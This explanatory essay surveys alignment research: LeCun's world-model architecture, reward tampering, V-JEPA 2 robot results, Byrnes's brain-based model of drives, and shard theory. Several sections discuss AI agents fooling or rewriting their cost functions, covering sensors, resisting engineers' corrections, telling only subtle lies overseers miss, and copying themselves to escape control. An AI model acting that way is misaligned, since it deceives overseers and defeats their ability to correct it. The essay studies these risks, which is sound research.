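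The AI with the heroin drips belongs mostly to the first group, since none of the five questions covers consent or health. The film belongs to the second, because the criterion includes joy but the network misjudges it. More labelled video might correct the error about the film, but it wouldn't prevent the drips if the labellers kept answering the same five questions. Wang and colleagues add that a planner can also be at fault if it treats a prediction as certain when the world model has correctly flagged it as unreliable.

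### Replies to the rest of the argument

A designer could add a penalty for unusual plans, so that the agent stays in situations where its learned parts are accurate. Byrnes thinks this idea may have some merit, but he doesn't know how to make it work. The obvious versions would also prevent the agent from having new ideas, which are much of the reason to build it.

One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's internal variables, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the score generalize better, but said that both problems would remain. It could also make labelling harder. If somebody feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of these the AI's variables represent at that moment, and a person can't easily tell. He also pointed out that the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its variables can shift, while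 the cost module that reads them is supposed to stay the same. A score that was accurate at first could therefore become wrong.

The commenter replied that "immutable" could just mean "learning very slowly", with people overseeing each change. The upper levels of the world model would then also have to change slowly, perhaps not much in any five-year period, so that the cost module and people's understanding of the AI could keep up. This would reduce the drift, but an agent whose general picture of the world barely changes in five years doesn't sound much like the fast learner LeCun wants.

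The same commenter proposed adding an "altruism controller" to the architecture. It would track how much the agent's plans are driven by its social drives and how much by its interest in things like power and resources. Power consumption might reasonably dominate when the robot is deciding how to move its arm, but people's happiness should dominate when it is planning its day. If a plan for the day came mostly from the wrong drives, the controller would make the agent reconsider.

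This could catch an agent stockpiling batteries. It would be less likely to catch the one making films, because a social drive gives that plan its low cost and the controller would detect a strong concern for human joy. The commenter conceded that the controller could fail or that the agent could tamper with it.

A more general reply is that the human brain resembles this architecture and people are often nice, so a solution probably exists. Byrnes has used this argument himself and considers it decent but far from conclusive. For all he knows, producing a nice person requires a human body and years of growing up in a human community, neither of which developers can easily give an AI.

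Finally, LeCun's paper sets out a vision and covers every part of the architecture briefly, but Byrnes doesn't accept this as an excuse. If somebody published a plan to engineer a new intelligent species and spent only a few sentences on whether it would care about humans, he would want all other work on the plan to stop until there was an answer. He worries that researchers could finish the world model and the planner first, and would then know how to build a capable, selfish AI but not a friendly one. This seems right, given that LeCun expects his project to succeed.

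The architecture has one advantage for researchers trying to solve the problem. Byrnes notes that they can assume the world model and the critic are separate structures in known locations, even if each is a mess of a trillion numbers. If researchers could interpret the critic well enough, they might be able to check the agent's goals directly, without a perfect intrinsic cost.

### Tampering with the cost module

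Byrnes's film-maker finds inputs that fool its cost module but leaves the module unchanged. A capable agent might also interfere with the module itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and distinguishes it from gaming, which leaves that process alone. It separates the problem of tampering with the reward function, for example by rewriting the program that computes it, from the problem of tampering with the function's input, as a robot does when it covers its dirt sensor.

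In the best-known real example, experimenters in the 1950s put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats press a button to switch on the current. The rats kept pressing, and even forgot to eat and sleep.

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward function depends on how it scores its plans. It can apply the function it has today to the states it predicts. Or it can predict what the function will output at the time, including any changes made to it in between. Everitt and colleagues' running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. It gets 1 point for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. Suppose it can bring in either one diamond or two rocks, and compare its scores once the objects are in place:

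| Plan | Score by today's function | Score by predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the function to reward rocks, then bring in two rocks | −2 | 2 |
| Let an engineer change the function to reward rocks, then bring in two rocks | −2 | 2 |

An agent that predicts the output of its reward function will rewrite that function, because the new one will give it a higher number. An agent that evaluates the same plan with its current function will give it a low score, because the plan ends with two rocks in the goal area. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this second approach current-RF (reward function) optimization and describes it as an elegant solution to this kind of tampering. The approach requires an agent that plans with a model, since it works by evaluating simulated states.

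LeCun's planner mostly evaluates future outcomes by its present costs, because it applies the cost module to predicted states. If the robot considers rewiring its intrinsic cost so that the output is always low, the present intrinsic cost still evaluates the predicted result, and it would assign a high cost to a robot with a flat battery. The prospect of a permanently low output therefore gives the planner no reason to interfere with the module, even if "immutable" turns out to mean only that the module is hard to reach.

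The critic, by contrast, learns from the intrinsic costs recorded in memory. If something once altered the module so that it produced low numbers, the memory would contain those numbers, and the critic would learn to predict low costs for the states that led up to them. The planner adds the critic's estimate to its total, so an agent that once tampered with the module by accident could start planning to do it again. A designer could reduce this risk by using a protected copy of the original module to recalculate the costs of remembered states before training the critic.

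Evaluating plans with today's cost function also doesn't prevent the other kind of tampering, in which the agent interferes with its sensors. LeCun's intrinsic cost is computed from the state that perception estimates or the world model predicts. If the world model has learned to predict what the camera will show, a plan to cover the lens leads to a predicted state with no visible dirt, and today's cost function will assign that state a low cost. To avoid this, the agent would have to represent the dirt under the sofa as existing whether or not it is visible to the camera.

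The second and third plans in the table have the same scores, though one is tampering and the other is an engineer fixing a mistake. An agent that predicts the cost function's output accepts both plans, while one that uses today's function rejects both and so has a reason to stop the engineer. Its protection of the cost function is therefore reassuring only if the function is right. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such updates as a form of reward tampering.

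### What V-JEPA 2 does

LeCun later helped build and test a world model along these lines. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The network learned to fill in missing parts of a video by predicting an abstract representation of them instead of the pixels. This lets it ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

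They then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how a robot arm's actions would change the scene. It learned from less than 62 hours of video of the arm, without rewards or labels to show which attempts had succeeded.

To set the robot a task, a person gives it a photograph of the desired result. Let z be the representation of what the camera sees now, s the position of the robot's hand and gripper, and z_goal the representation of the photograph. For a sequence of actions a, the robot minimizes

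E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where P is the world model's prediction of the scene after the last action. Each representation contains 360,448 numbers. The formula adds up the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and those for the photograph.

The robot starts with random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, and samples new ones near them. After several rounds, it carries out the first action and plans again. Each action can move the hand at most about 13 cm.

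The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that hadn't contributed any training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot actions. The average success rates across the two laboratories were:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
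| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, so the individual figures are rough. For example, the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one in a separate test, though the first task includes the second. Overall, V-JEPA 2-AC still clearly outperformed Octo. It also did better than planning with Cosmos, a model that predicts video. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task and took 4 minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

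This supports LeCun's claim that an agent can learn a useful world model mostly by watching and then plan with it. It doesn't test his ideas about motivation, because Assran and colleagues' planner judges actions only by how close their predicted result is to a photograph of the goal. Its formula has no terms for hunger or empathy, and no critic.

People also did work that LeCun assigns to the configurator. For the pick-and-place tasks, the robot needed two intermediate photographs, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination. It worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final photograph for 4, on a schedule fixed in advance. Assran and colleagues say that without the intermediate photographs the robot would have to plan further ahead, which is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.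 They also had to try camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

A photograph used as a criterion includes everything in view, so if it shows a vase standing on the table, knocking the vase over will increase the distance even if the designer never thought about it. But nobody has chosen how much the vase counts compared with the cup, since that depends on how the network represents the two. The formula also scores only what the picture would show after the last action in the plan, so it assigns no cost to how the arm gets there or to anything outside the picture.

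Some of the systems Wang and colleagues survey come closer to having a guardrail. SafeDreamer, for example, uses a world model with a safety cost as well as a reward. They caution that safety results from such systems hold only for the costs the designers specified. Meeting a limit on such a cost doesn't prove that the agent predicted the real cost correctly, or that the designers thought of every relevant harm.

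## Byrnes's brain-based model of innate drives and learned values

Steven Byrnes criticized LeCun for not working out what should go into the fixed cost module. In his own research, he looks for clues in the human brain, which combines fixed drives with a learned world model and often produces kind people. He wants to know how this happens, in case researchers build AI that works on similar principles.

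Byrnes presents his model as what he currently believes, not as neuroscience consensus, which he jokes never exists. In a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he acknowledges that even his premise that the brain uses reinforcement learning is controversial, though he thinks much of that dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

### Thoughts, scorecards and fixed circuits

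In the post series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and it learns all its content during a person's life. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are mostly innate. It contains drives such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry, so its role is roughly that of LeCun's intrinsic cost.

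A decision starts when the Thought Generator, which corresponds roughly to the cortex, produces a thought. A thought can be anything a person has in mind, such as a memory, a sight or a plan to go to the gym. The Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors, then each predict a different signal from the Steering Subsystem. One might predict the reaction to a sweet taste, and another crying. Together, the predictions form a scorecard for the thought.

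The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with signals it receives directly, such as pain or hunger, to produce a valence, a measure of how good or bad the thought is overall. A thought with a high valence persists and can control behaviour. If the valence is very negative, the brain drops the thought and the Thought Generator produces another.

People therefore often compare plans one after another, as when someone decides to go to the gym and then considers going to the café instead. Brain recordings suggest that rats do something similar at a fork in a maze, imagining each route in turn.

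### Why fixed circuits need a scorecard

Genes can build a circuit that responds to a sweet taste or to the sight of something slithering, but not one that responds to the thought of a bakery. The world model starts out empty, so genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent bakeries.

The Thought Assessors solve this problem by translating inputs from anywhere in the learned world model into outputs that each have a fixed meaning. For example, one assessor might learn that thoughts of kittens shivering in the rain tend to come before crying. The Steering Subsystem receives the prediction of crying and doesn't need to represent kittens.

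A robot's designer could use the same arrangement. The fixed code might give a high score to plans that lead to charging when the battery is low, and a learned predictor would estimate whether a given plan leads to charging. LeCun's immutable cost module reads variables whose meaning shifts as the world model learns, and this arrangement would reduce that problem. The predictor can also keep learning, because every actual charge shows whether its prediction was right. A predictor of human happiness would be much harder to correct this way, because no simple sensor can check it.

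The circuits that compute rewards must not learn to maximize them. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain changes after any bad experience to make the experience less likely to recur. On a camping trip, Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. His brain might learn to avoid camping, but it might also learn to keep his eyes shut when something scuttles, or to stop recognizing spiders. LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable for a similar reason.

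### Deferring, overriding and the salt experiment

One entry on the scorecard, the model's critic, is a prediction of the valence itself, based on the valence of similar thoughts in the past. In what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", the Steering Subsystem uses this prediction as the valence. In "override mode", it instead works out the valence from its own sensory inputs or from other entries on the scorecard.

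His main example of an override comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Each time a metal lever came out of the wall of a rat's cage, a device squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth eight seconds later. The rats came to dislike the lever, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected them with chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt, a state they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, before they had tasted any salt in that state.

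This is hard to explain with a critic trained only on past rewards, because every earlier appearance of the lever had ended in disgust. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that another assessor had been predicting salt all along. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, so once the rats felt deprived, the same prediction produced a positive valence.

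In another experiment, rats didn't make this kind of adjustment. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later tested while thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar-water while thirsty favoured the lever.

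Byrnes suggests that timing partly explains the difference. He thinks predictions of specific bodily reactions fade quickly when the outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away, while the valence guess extends much further ahead. The salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats would have had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related test, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full but seldom opened the flap to get the food.

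Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls.

If Byrnes is right, innate drives strongly and directly influence what is about to happen, but longer plans depend mostly on the learned valence guess. A designer who copied this design couldn't rely on a fixed rule against some harm to stop a plan that would cause it next month, unless the learned guess about the plan was also negative.

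The salt experiment fits his model but doesn't favor it over others. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* accounts for similar results by letting the body's state change how attractive a learned cue is. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive to a standard reinforcement learner, so that the reward depends on how far the body is from its set level, much as in Psi. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below baseline in normal conditions but produced large peaks when the rats lacked sodium. Byrnes's model and the other two can all accommodate that finding.

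Byrnes also raises a simpler explanation, which he considers less likely but worth checking. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, in which case an ordinary critic could have generalized from those occasions.

### From a first taste of cake to a plan

Byrnes uses prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, to illustrate how a drive becomes a goal. Before his first bite, he would have said the cake would be good, but his Thought Assessors predicted only a mild reaction. When he tasted it, one copy of the taste signal went to his cortex and another to his brainstem, where innate circuits responded strongly. The Steering Subsystem then sent the assessors a correction.

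The assessors assign credit to whatever thought is active at the time, in this case "myself eating prinsesstårta". That thought then has a positive valence, so a simple innate reaction to a taste has become a desire for something in his world model. Credit can go to the wrong thought. On a date, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once mistook a flutter in her stomach for love, and found out later that evening that she was coming down with flu.

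Two years later, the desire can produce a plan. An idle thought about cake often comes before thinking about how to get some, which often comes before a workable plan, which sometimes comes before cake. The assessors learn this pattern early in life, so each of these thoughts gets some of the cake's valence, and the ones closer to eating get more. With some invented numbers:

| Thought | Valence | Valence when nauseous |
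|---|---|---|
| Idly imagining the cake | 1 | 0 |
| Taking a nap | 2 | 2 |
| Working out how to get a cake | 3 | 1 |
| Phoning the bakery | 5 | 1 |

If the idle thought leads to a thought about how to get a cake, the second thought is more appealing than the nap, and phoning the bakery is more appealing than either. No part of the brain has to start with an explicit goal of eating cake and reason backwards from it.

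When Byrnes feels nauseous, the assessors still predict that phoning the bakery will lead to eating, so the Steering Subsystem gives the thought a lower rating. He may order the cake anyway if he thinks of himself as a sensible person who plans ahead, because that is a different thought with its own scorecard.

One reader objected that vividly imagining a cake activates the idea of eating it more strongly than looking up the nearest cash machine does, even though the latter is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell a plan from a fantasy, so the brain must contain some signal that distinguishes them, and the assessors can learn that plans lead to reward more often. He later rewrote this part of the account and says he has no rigorous model of it.

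*social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that the cake example doesn't show a general ability to plan, because Byrnes could have learned from other people to associate wanting food with ordering it. The model can accommodate this, since the Thought Generator can learn from other people which thoughts to propose. But if the objection is right, the example is weaker evidence that people can plan how to get something without having been shown how.

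The same learning process blurs the difference between means and ends. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, the thought of taking out the phone had a positive valence of its own, and he would do it without knowing why. This resembles the conflation that Marklund and colleagues studied, but here it arises in the learned values even if the reward function is unchanged.

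### Why the reward doesn't determine the motivation

Many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses this as an example of goal misgeneralisation in humans. The brain's reward function would rate taking such a drug as good, but the learned valence guess is negative, and people act on the guess.

Suppose the thought of taking a drug has a valence of −5, but taking it would produce a reward of +10. The valence is a guess about the reward, and one dose would start to correct it. If the person never takes the drug, the valence stays at −5. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as when someone with an opioid addiction takes naltrexone, which blocks the pleasure of the drug.

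This is usually good for the person, but it should worry a programmer in evolution's position. If an AI can avoid the experiences that would correct its values, or edit its reward function to match those values, the programmer can't work out the AI's goals by reading that function.

The example also suggests that a brain-like AI wouldn't necessarily want to maximize its reward signal, as the rats with electrodes in their brains seemed to. To want that, it would have to learn the idea of its own reward and come to value it above everything else. Byrnes expects such an AI to have at least a weak desire for reward, just as most people like to feel good but care about other things too.

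### Rewards that see only behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from a school of psychology that ignored thoughts and feelings. Nearly all reward functions in the AI literature are behaviorist, including points for winning a game and scores from a model trained on human judgements. A reward for curiosity is an exception, because it depends on what the agent already knows.

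In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that such reward functions will eventually produce a scheming AI, one that acts cooperative while secretly looking for chances to escape control or do something terrible. He starts from the fact that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects.

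Suppose a lie earns an AI 3 points if nobody notices and costs it 10 if somebody does, while honesty earns 0. Overseers catch half of all lies, so the average lie scores 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5, and the penalty appears to work. But suppose half the lies are clumsy and half are subtle:

| Type of lie | Chance of getting caught | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 95% | 0.05 × 3 − 0.95 × 10 = −9.35 |
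| Subtle | 5% | 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35 |

An AI that can distinguish subtle lies from obvious ones learns to tell only the subtle ones. A penalty above 57 points would make subtle lies lose points on average too, but lying would gain points again if the AI found lies that overseers catch even less often.

The same motivation that leads an AI to tell subtle lies could also lead to disaster. If an AI could copy itself onto the internet without getting caught, the copy could gather money and computing power and use them to help the original earn more of almost any reward. An AI that had learned to like breaking rules undetected would therefore find this idea attractive, and would deny it if asked whether it would do this.

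Byrnes says this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that earns the most reward. The claim about lies seems much stronger than the claim about escape, since an AI would have told many subtle lies during training but would never have escaped. He expects the general preference for undetected rule-breaking to carry over. In *Self-dialogue*, the longer version of the argument from earlier in 2025, he wrote that he had long been confused about whether such rewards would make a brain-like AI scheme.

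### Objections to the scheming argument

Developers could set traps, giving the AI apparent chances to misbehave and penalizing it when it takes them. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the AI wants. A prisoner punished several times for trying to escape still wants to leave, and if a riot leaves the gates open and the guards dead, he will go. Similarly, an AI that falls into a trap learns that this particular chance wasn't real. Byrnes still recommends traps as a check on whether the AI is safe.

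An AI that has hardly ever told an undetected lie might also learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". If the AI has often benefited from such lies, learning the exception shouldn't be too hard, since much less capable systems can already learn exceptions. For example, a system that plays Pac-Man can learn that touching ghosts is bad except when they turn blue.

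Another proposal is to reward each of the AI's steps according to whether overseers approve of it, regardless of its later results. This gives the AI less reason to seek power for the long term. Byrnes rejects the proposal mainly because he thinks it would make the AI less capable. That may explain why companies wouldn't use this method, but it doesn't show that the method would be unsafe.

Byrnes changed his view somewhat on whether AI assistants could help people with oversight. A commenter on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* suggested starting with humans who don't scheme and having each trustworthy AI help oversee the next one. Byrnes accepted this as a valid counterargument and revised the post. He now grants that such assistants might keep an AI from getting much worse. But he expects them to miss some misbehaviour, so the AI would still learn to want to get away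 with things. He compares this to how adults can easily keep a small child out of a rocket but can't easily stop the child from wanting to go to space.

Byrnes limits his claim to what the AI wants. Even if he is right, an AI that wants to escape may never get the chance, so his argument isn't an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

Finally, people have trained chatbots on human feedback for years without producing any obvious desire to launch coups. Byrnes replies that this training is a weak form of reinforcement learning. As of 2025, he thought language models got most of their abilities from predicting text and that developers limited how far feedback could change them. He is more worried about newer training on tasks with checkable answers, because the resulting models have lied and cheated. The chatbots are limited evidence against a prediction about much stronger reinforcement learners,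 but they don't support it either.

### Social drives as rewards for thoughts

Byrnes thinks people avoid some of this problem because their reward functions also respond to what they are thinking. He imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself.

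Fear of spiders is a simpler example of how this could work. The Steering Subsystem can detect a big spider in view, but it cannot directly detect one under the bed. The assessors learn to predict fear from the sight of spiders, and this prediction generalizes to the thought of a spider nearby. The Steering Subsystem responds to the prediction with a real penalty, so closing one's eyes doesn't stop the penalty.

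Byrnes suggests that compassion works in a similar way. Innate circuits detect faces and voices, and a learned predictor uses them to learn what it is like for a person to be happy or in pain. The predictor learns only when somebody is physically present, but it keeps responding when they are absent. People can therefore feel bad about cheating an absent friend, and they don't unlearn that feeling just because the friend never finds out.

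He calls the resulting signal Sympathy Reward. A second signal, Approval Reward, comes from impressing people one admires, and a weaker version comes from imagining their approval. He guesses that many people imagine it thousands of times a day and experience it as pride. Approval Reward can lead someone to scheme to impress a friend tomorrow, but pride also rewards them for how they are behaving now, even when nobody is watching.

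This is a promising answer to the lying problem, because a penalty for thinking about deceiving someone could apply even when the lie would go undetected. But it gives the AI a reason to think about its actions in ways that avoid the penalty, much as people avoid reading about suffering they could relieve. Byrnes acknowledges that his argument about scheming also applies to some rewards of this kind, and that he hasn't fully explained when that argument fails. An AI might also feel compassion for other AIs but not for people. He considers his account of the social drives a hypothesis that needs much more experimental data, including maps of the connections between neurons.

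Byrnes also considers giving different parts of an AI different rewards. When a young bird practises, the circuits controlling its song need more reward when it sings well, but the circuits that decide whether to practise need more reward when it sings badly, because that is when it needs the practice. Byrnes notes that birds do have separate signals for these two purposes. He suggests that the part of an AI that talks to people could similarly be rewarded only for clarity and honesty, not for the success of the project it is describing. He has no specific design for this.

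### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

Byrnes uses "sculpting" for the way learning shapes an agent's desires to fit its reward. With too much sculpting, the desires fit every mistake in the reward function, and the agent might kidnap its overseers' families to get good feedback. If sculpting stops too early, the desires keep whatever errors they had at that point.

The cleaning robot could fail in both ways. Suppose its reward comes from a dirt sensor, and training has taught it to value removing dark patches. Then a cloth falls over the sensor, and the robot gets a high reward. If it is still learning, it may come to value covering the sensor. If the designer had already stopped its learning, it would keep trying to clean, but it would also keep scrubbing the black rug.

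Stopping all learning at a fixed time is therefore too crude, as Byrnes says. Stopping it selectively could work better, as with the compassion predictor that learns only when people are present. The robot's values, for example, might change only when a second sensor confirms that the first is uncovered. That would prevent this particular mistake, but the designer would have to anticipate every situation in which the reward can't be trusted.

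One commenter proposed designs for an AI's goals that would let people shut it down or monitor it. Byrnes replied that choosing a motivation and designing a reward function are different problems, because people can describe a motivation in words, but a reward function has to be runnable code. He added that if somebody could write the desired motivation perfectly in code, they could put it straight into the planner and wouldn't need a reward function.

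### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who set out shard theory in 2022, start from similar assumptions about the brain but are more optimistic about imperfect rewards. In their theory, when a baby tastes juice, the reward strengthens the mental processes that led to it, such as the decision to reach for a carton. These processes gradually grow into a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. An adult has many shards, perhaps for juice, friends and honesty, and together they determine which plans the adult adopts.

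On this view, reward shapes an agent's values, but the agent doesn't usually seek reward itself. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent has no automatic reason to care about reward. For example, someone who values friends and health can avoid a drug because it would change those values.

Byrnes agrees with much of this. In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, he writes that whether reinforcement learning produces an agent that cares about reward, or even knows about it, depends on the algorithm. The most important disagreement for design is about what happens as the agent keeps learning. Byrnes expects its desires to match the reward more and more closely unless something prevents it, while shard theory gives more weight to values that form early and that the agent then acts to protect.

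In the example of the subtle lies, an AI that comes to value honesty before it discovers that such lies earn a reward may never tell one. Like the person who never tries the drug, it would then never receive the 2.35 points that would weaken its honesty. Byrnes would reply that an AI can't learn to follow rules without sometimes breaking them, and that some of those violations will go unnoticed and earn a reward.

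Some researchers think training could produce agents that do seek reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this is a natural hypothesis because reward-seeking is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning, whereas an agent with an unrelated goal would first have to work out that doing well in training serves that goal. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours reasoning about how to get reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, more varied training favours reward-seeking, even if the agent is unlikely to reason that way at first. This is plausibly because training reinforces a habit suited to one task only in that task, but reinforces reward-seeking in all of them. The model doesn't establish how varied a real AI's training would have to be.

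Experiments could help separate these views. Researchers could train an agent to be honest with overseers who catch every lie, then with overseers who miss a known share of them. On Byrnes's view, the agent will gradually learn to lie where the overseers are weak. If shard theory is right that early values can protect themselves, an agent that values honesty strongly enough should keep avoiding lies, and the length of the first stage should matter a lot. The researchers would also have to record how often the agent tries lying, because an agent that never lies can't learn that lying is rewarded.

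In a second experiment, researchers could tell a trained agent about an unintended way to earn reward that it has never tried, such as covering a sensor. An agent that seeks reward should cover the sensor, while one that values clean floors should leave it uncovered. Comparing agents trained on few tasks with agents trained on many would also test the toy model's prediction.

A capable scheming agent might recognize either experiment and behave well until it was over. The clearest results would therefore come from agents too weak to recognize a test, or from methods that can read an agent's learned values directly. But results from weak agents might not carry over to stronger ones, which may discover subtle lies that the weak agents never tried.

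## Robots that turn a person's request into drives

In Byrnes's model, a designer has to write an agent's innate drives in code. Most people who use a robot can't write code and will tell it what they want. Researchers in Italy, Spain and France have been working on robots that turn such requests into drives.

In open-ended learning, a robot explores by itself, sets its own goals and practises reaching them before anybody gives it a task. Built-in rewards for novelty or for improving a skill keep it practising. But these rewards don't depend on what the robot's owner needs, so a robot bought for a fruit shop might spend a week getting better at opening and closing a drawer.

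### Purposes, needs, missions and goals

In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) define a purpose as what people want a robot to learn, do or not do, wherever it is. For example, "sort the fruit into different containers" is a purpose that applies both in a kitchen with apples and pears and in a shop with bananas and pineapples.

The robot must have its own version of each purpose. If the designer builds it in, as with keeping the battery charged, it is called a need. If the robot acquires it later, for instance from a user's instructions, it is called a mission. An earlier version of the framework used the term "desires" for both. In each new place, the robot works out which states would satisfy its needs and missions, and these states become its goals.

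Let e be an abstract description of a situation and U(e) its utility, meaning how desirable it is. A purpose is the set of descriptions that matter, P = {e : U(e) ≠ 0}. If f turns the robot's observation o into a description, the robot's goal in that place is

G = {o : f(o) ∈ P}

Each observation gets the utility of its description. Negative utilities mark things to avoid, so a purpose such as "do not harm living beings" could protect animals the designer had never heard of, as long as f classifies them as alive.

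The framework divides the problem of directing such a robot into parts. Alignment is matching the robot's purposes to people's, grounding is finding the right goals for a purpose in a particular place, and arbitration is settling conflicts between purposes. The robot also has to learn the skills to reach its goals.

Baldassarre and colleagues count a robot as aligned only if the same states of the world satisfy its goal and the user's goal. A robot that sorts fruit by size when the user meant by kind has an alignment problem, whereas one that understands the request but mistakes a wax pear for a real one has a grounding problem. A robot that covers its camera so that it can't see unsorted fruit is also not aligned, because alignment depends on the state of the world rather than on what the robot observes. This is the right standard, but someone outside the robot has to apply it, because the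 robot has only its observations.

### Choosing between purposes

A robot can rank its purposes strictly, so that safety always comes before any errand, or it can weigh them against each other. To weigh them, Baldassarre and colleagues add up

U = Σ πᵢ × Uᵢ

where Uᵢ is the utility of a situation for purpose i and πᵢ is the priority of that purpose. When one purpose should give way to another, they recommend changing the priorities and leaving the utilities alone. The utilities rank outcomes within a purpose, and changing them could distort that ranking.

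For example, a hypothetical robot has a built-in need to recharge, with priority 2. Its user gives it a mission to visit a smiling person during the day, with priority 10. The robot visits so persistently that it risks running out of charge. At night it has no reason to visit or avoid anyone, and it disturbs someone who is asleep. The user lowers the mission's priority to 5 and adds a negative utility for approaching people at night. The robot then recharges when necessary and lets people sleep.

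The negative utility should work because it adds something the mission left out. Lowering the priority to 5 may not. If each utility is at most 1, a visit is worth up to 5 and charging an empty battery is worth 2, so the robot may still choose the visit. The framework also lets a robot choose at random, as CLARION does, with probabilities that in the simplest case are proportional to exp(πU). The lower priority would then raise the robot's chance of charging from 0.03% to about 5%, which helps little when the battery is nearly flat. The user would have to set the priority below 2 or make each visit less valuable than the last.

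An earlier experiment supports this reading. Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021), in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, gave a Baxter robot three drives: assembling parts, getting an approving gesture from a supervisor, and having enough light for its cameras. Each drive started with a weight of 0.5. Every 500 time steps, a program could try new weights, and it kept those that satisfied the drives better overall. Halfway through the 40 intervals, the robot was also required to show each part to the supervisor, and the weights adapted. Romero and colleagues concluded that the robot's behaviour depended on the relative order of the weights, not their absolute values. Their drives were either satisfied or unsatisfied, so the conclusion may not hold for drives that vary by degree. In the story above, however, visiting ranks above charging whether its priority is 5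 or 10.

### Practising with the right objects

A person may ask a robot for one result or for a range of skills. The robot satisfies "Sort the fruit" once it has arranged the fruit in any suitable way. "Learn to handle fruit" requires it to become competent at as many fruit-handling tasks as possible, because the user will choose among them later.

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested this broader kind of request in simulation. A robot arm stood in the middle of a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. A user told it to "learn to manipulate blue objects", or green ones. An object detector listed what was on the table, and a language model picked out the objects relevant to the request.

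The robot then began practicing with its arm near a relevant object. Its reward had three equal parts. The first was for situations where several models made different predictions, which is a measure of novelty. The second was for bringing the hand within 15 cm of the object, and the third was for lifting the object at least 5 cm.

Cartoni and colleagues tested the robot on 24 goals, each given as an image: 6 arm postures, 2 goals of reaching a cube, 8 of pushing one and 8 of picking one up and placing it in a box. They compared it with LEXA, the novelty-seeking system it was built on, and with their own version of a related system called ALAN. On tasks with the relevant cube, the purpose-directed robot did significantly better than both. It learned to pick up the cube and place it in a box, which the others hadn't started to do, but it lost some performance on unrelated tasks.

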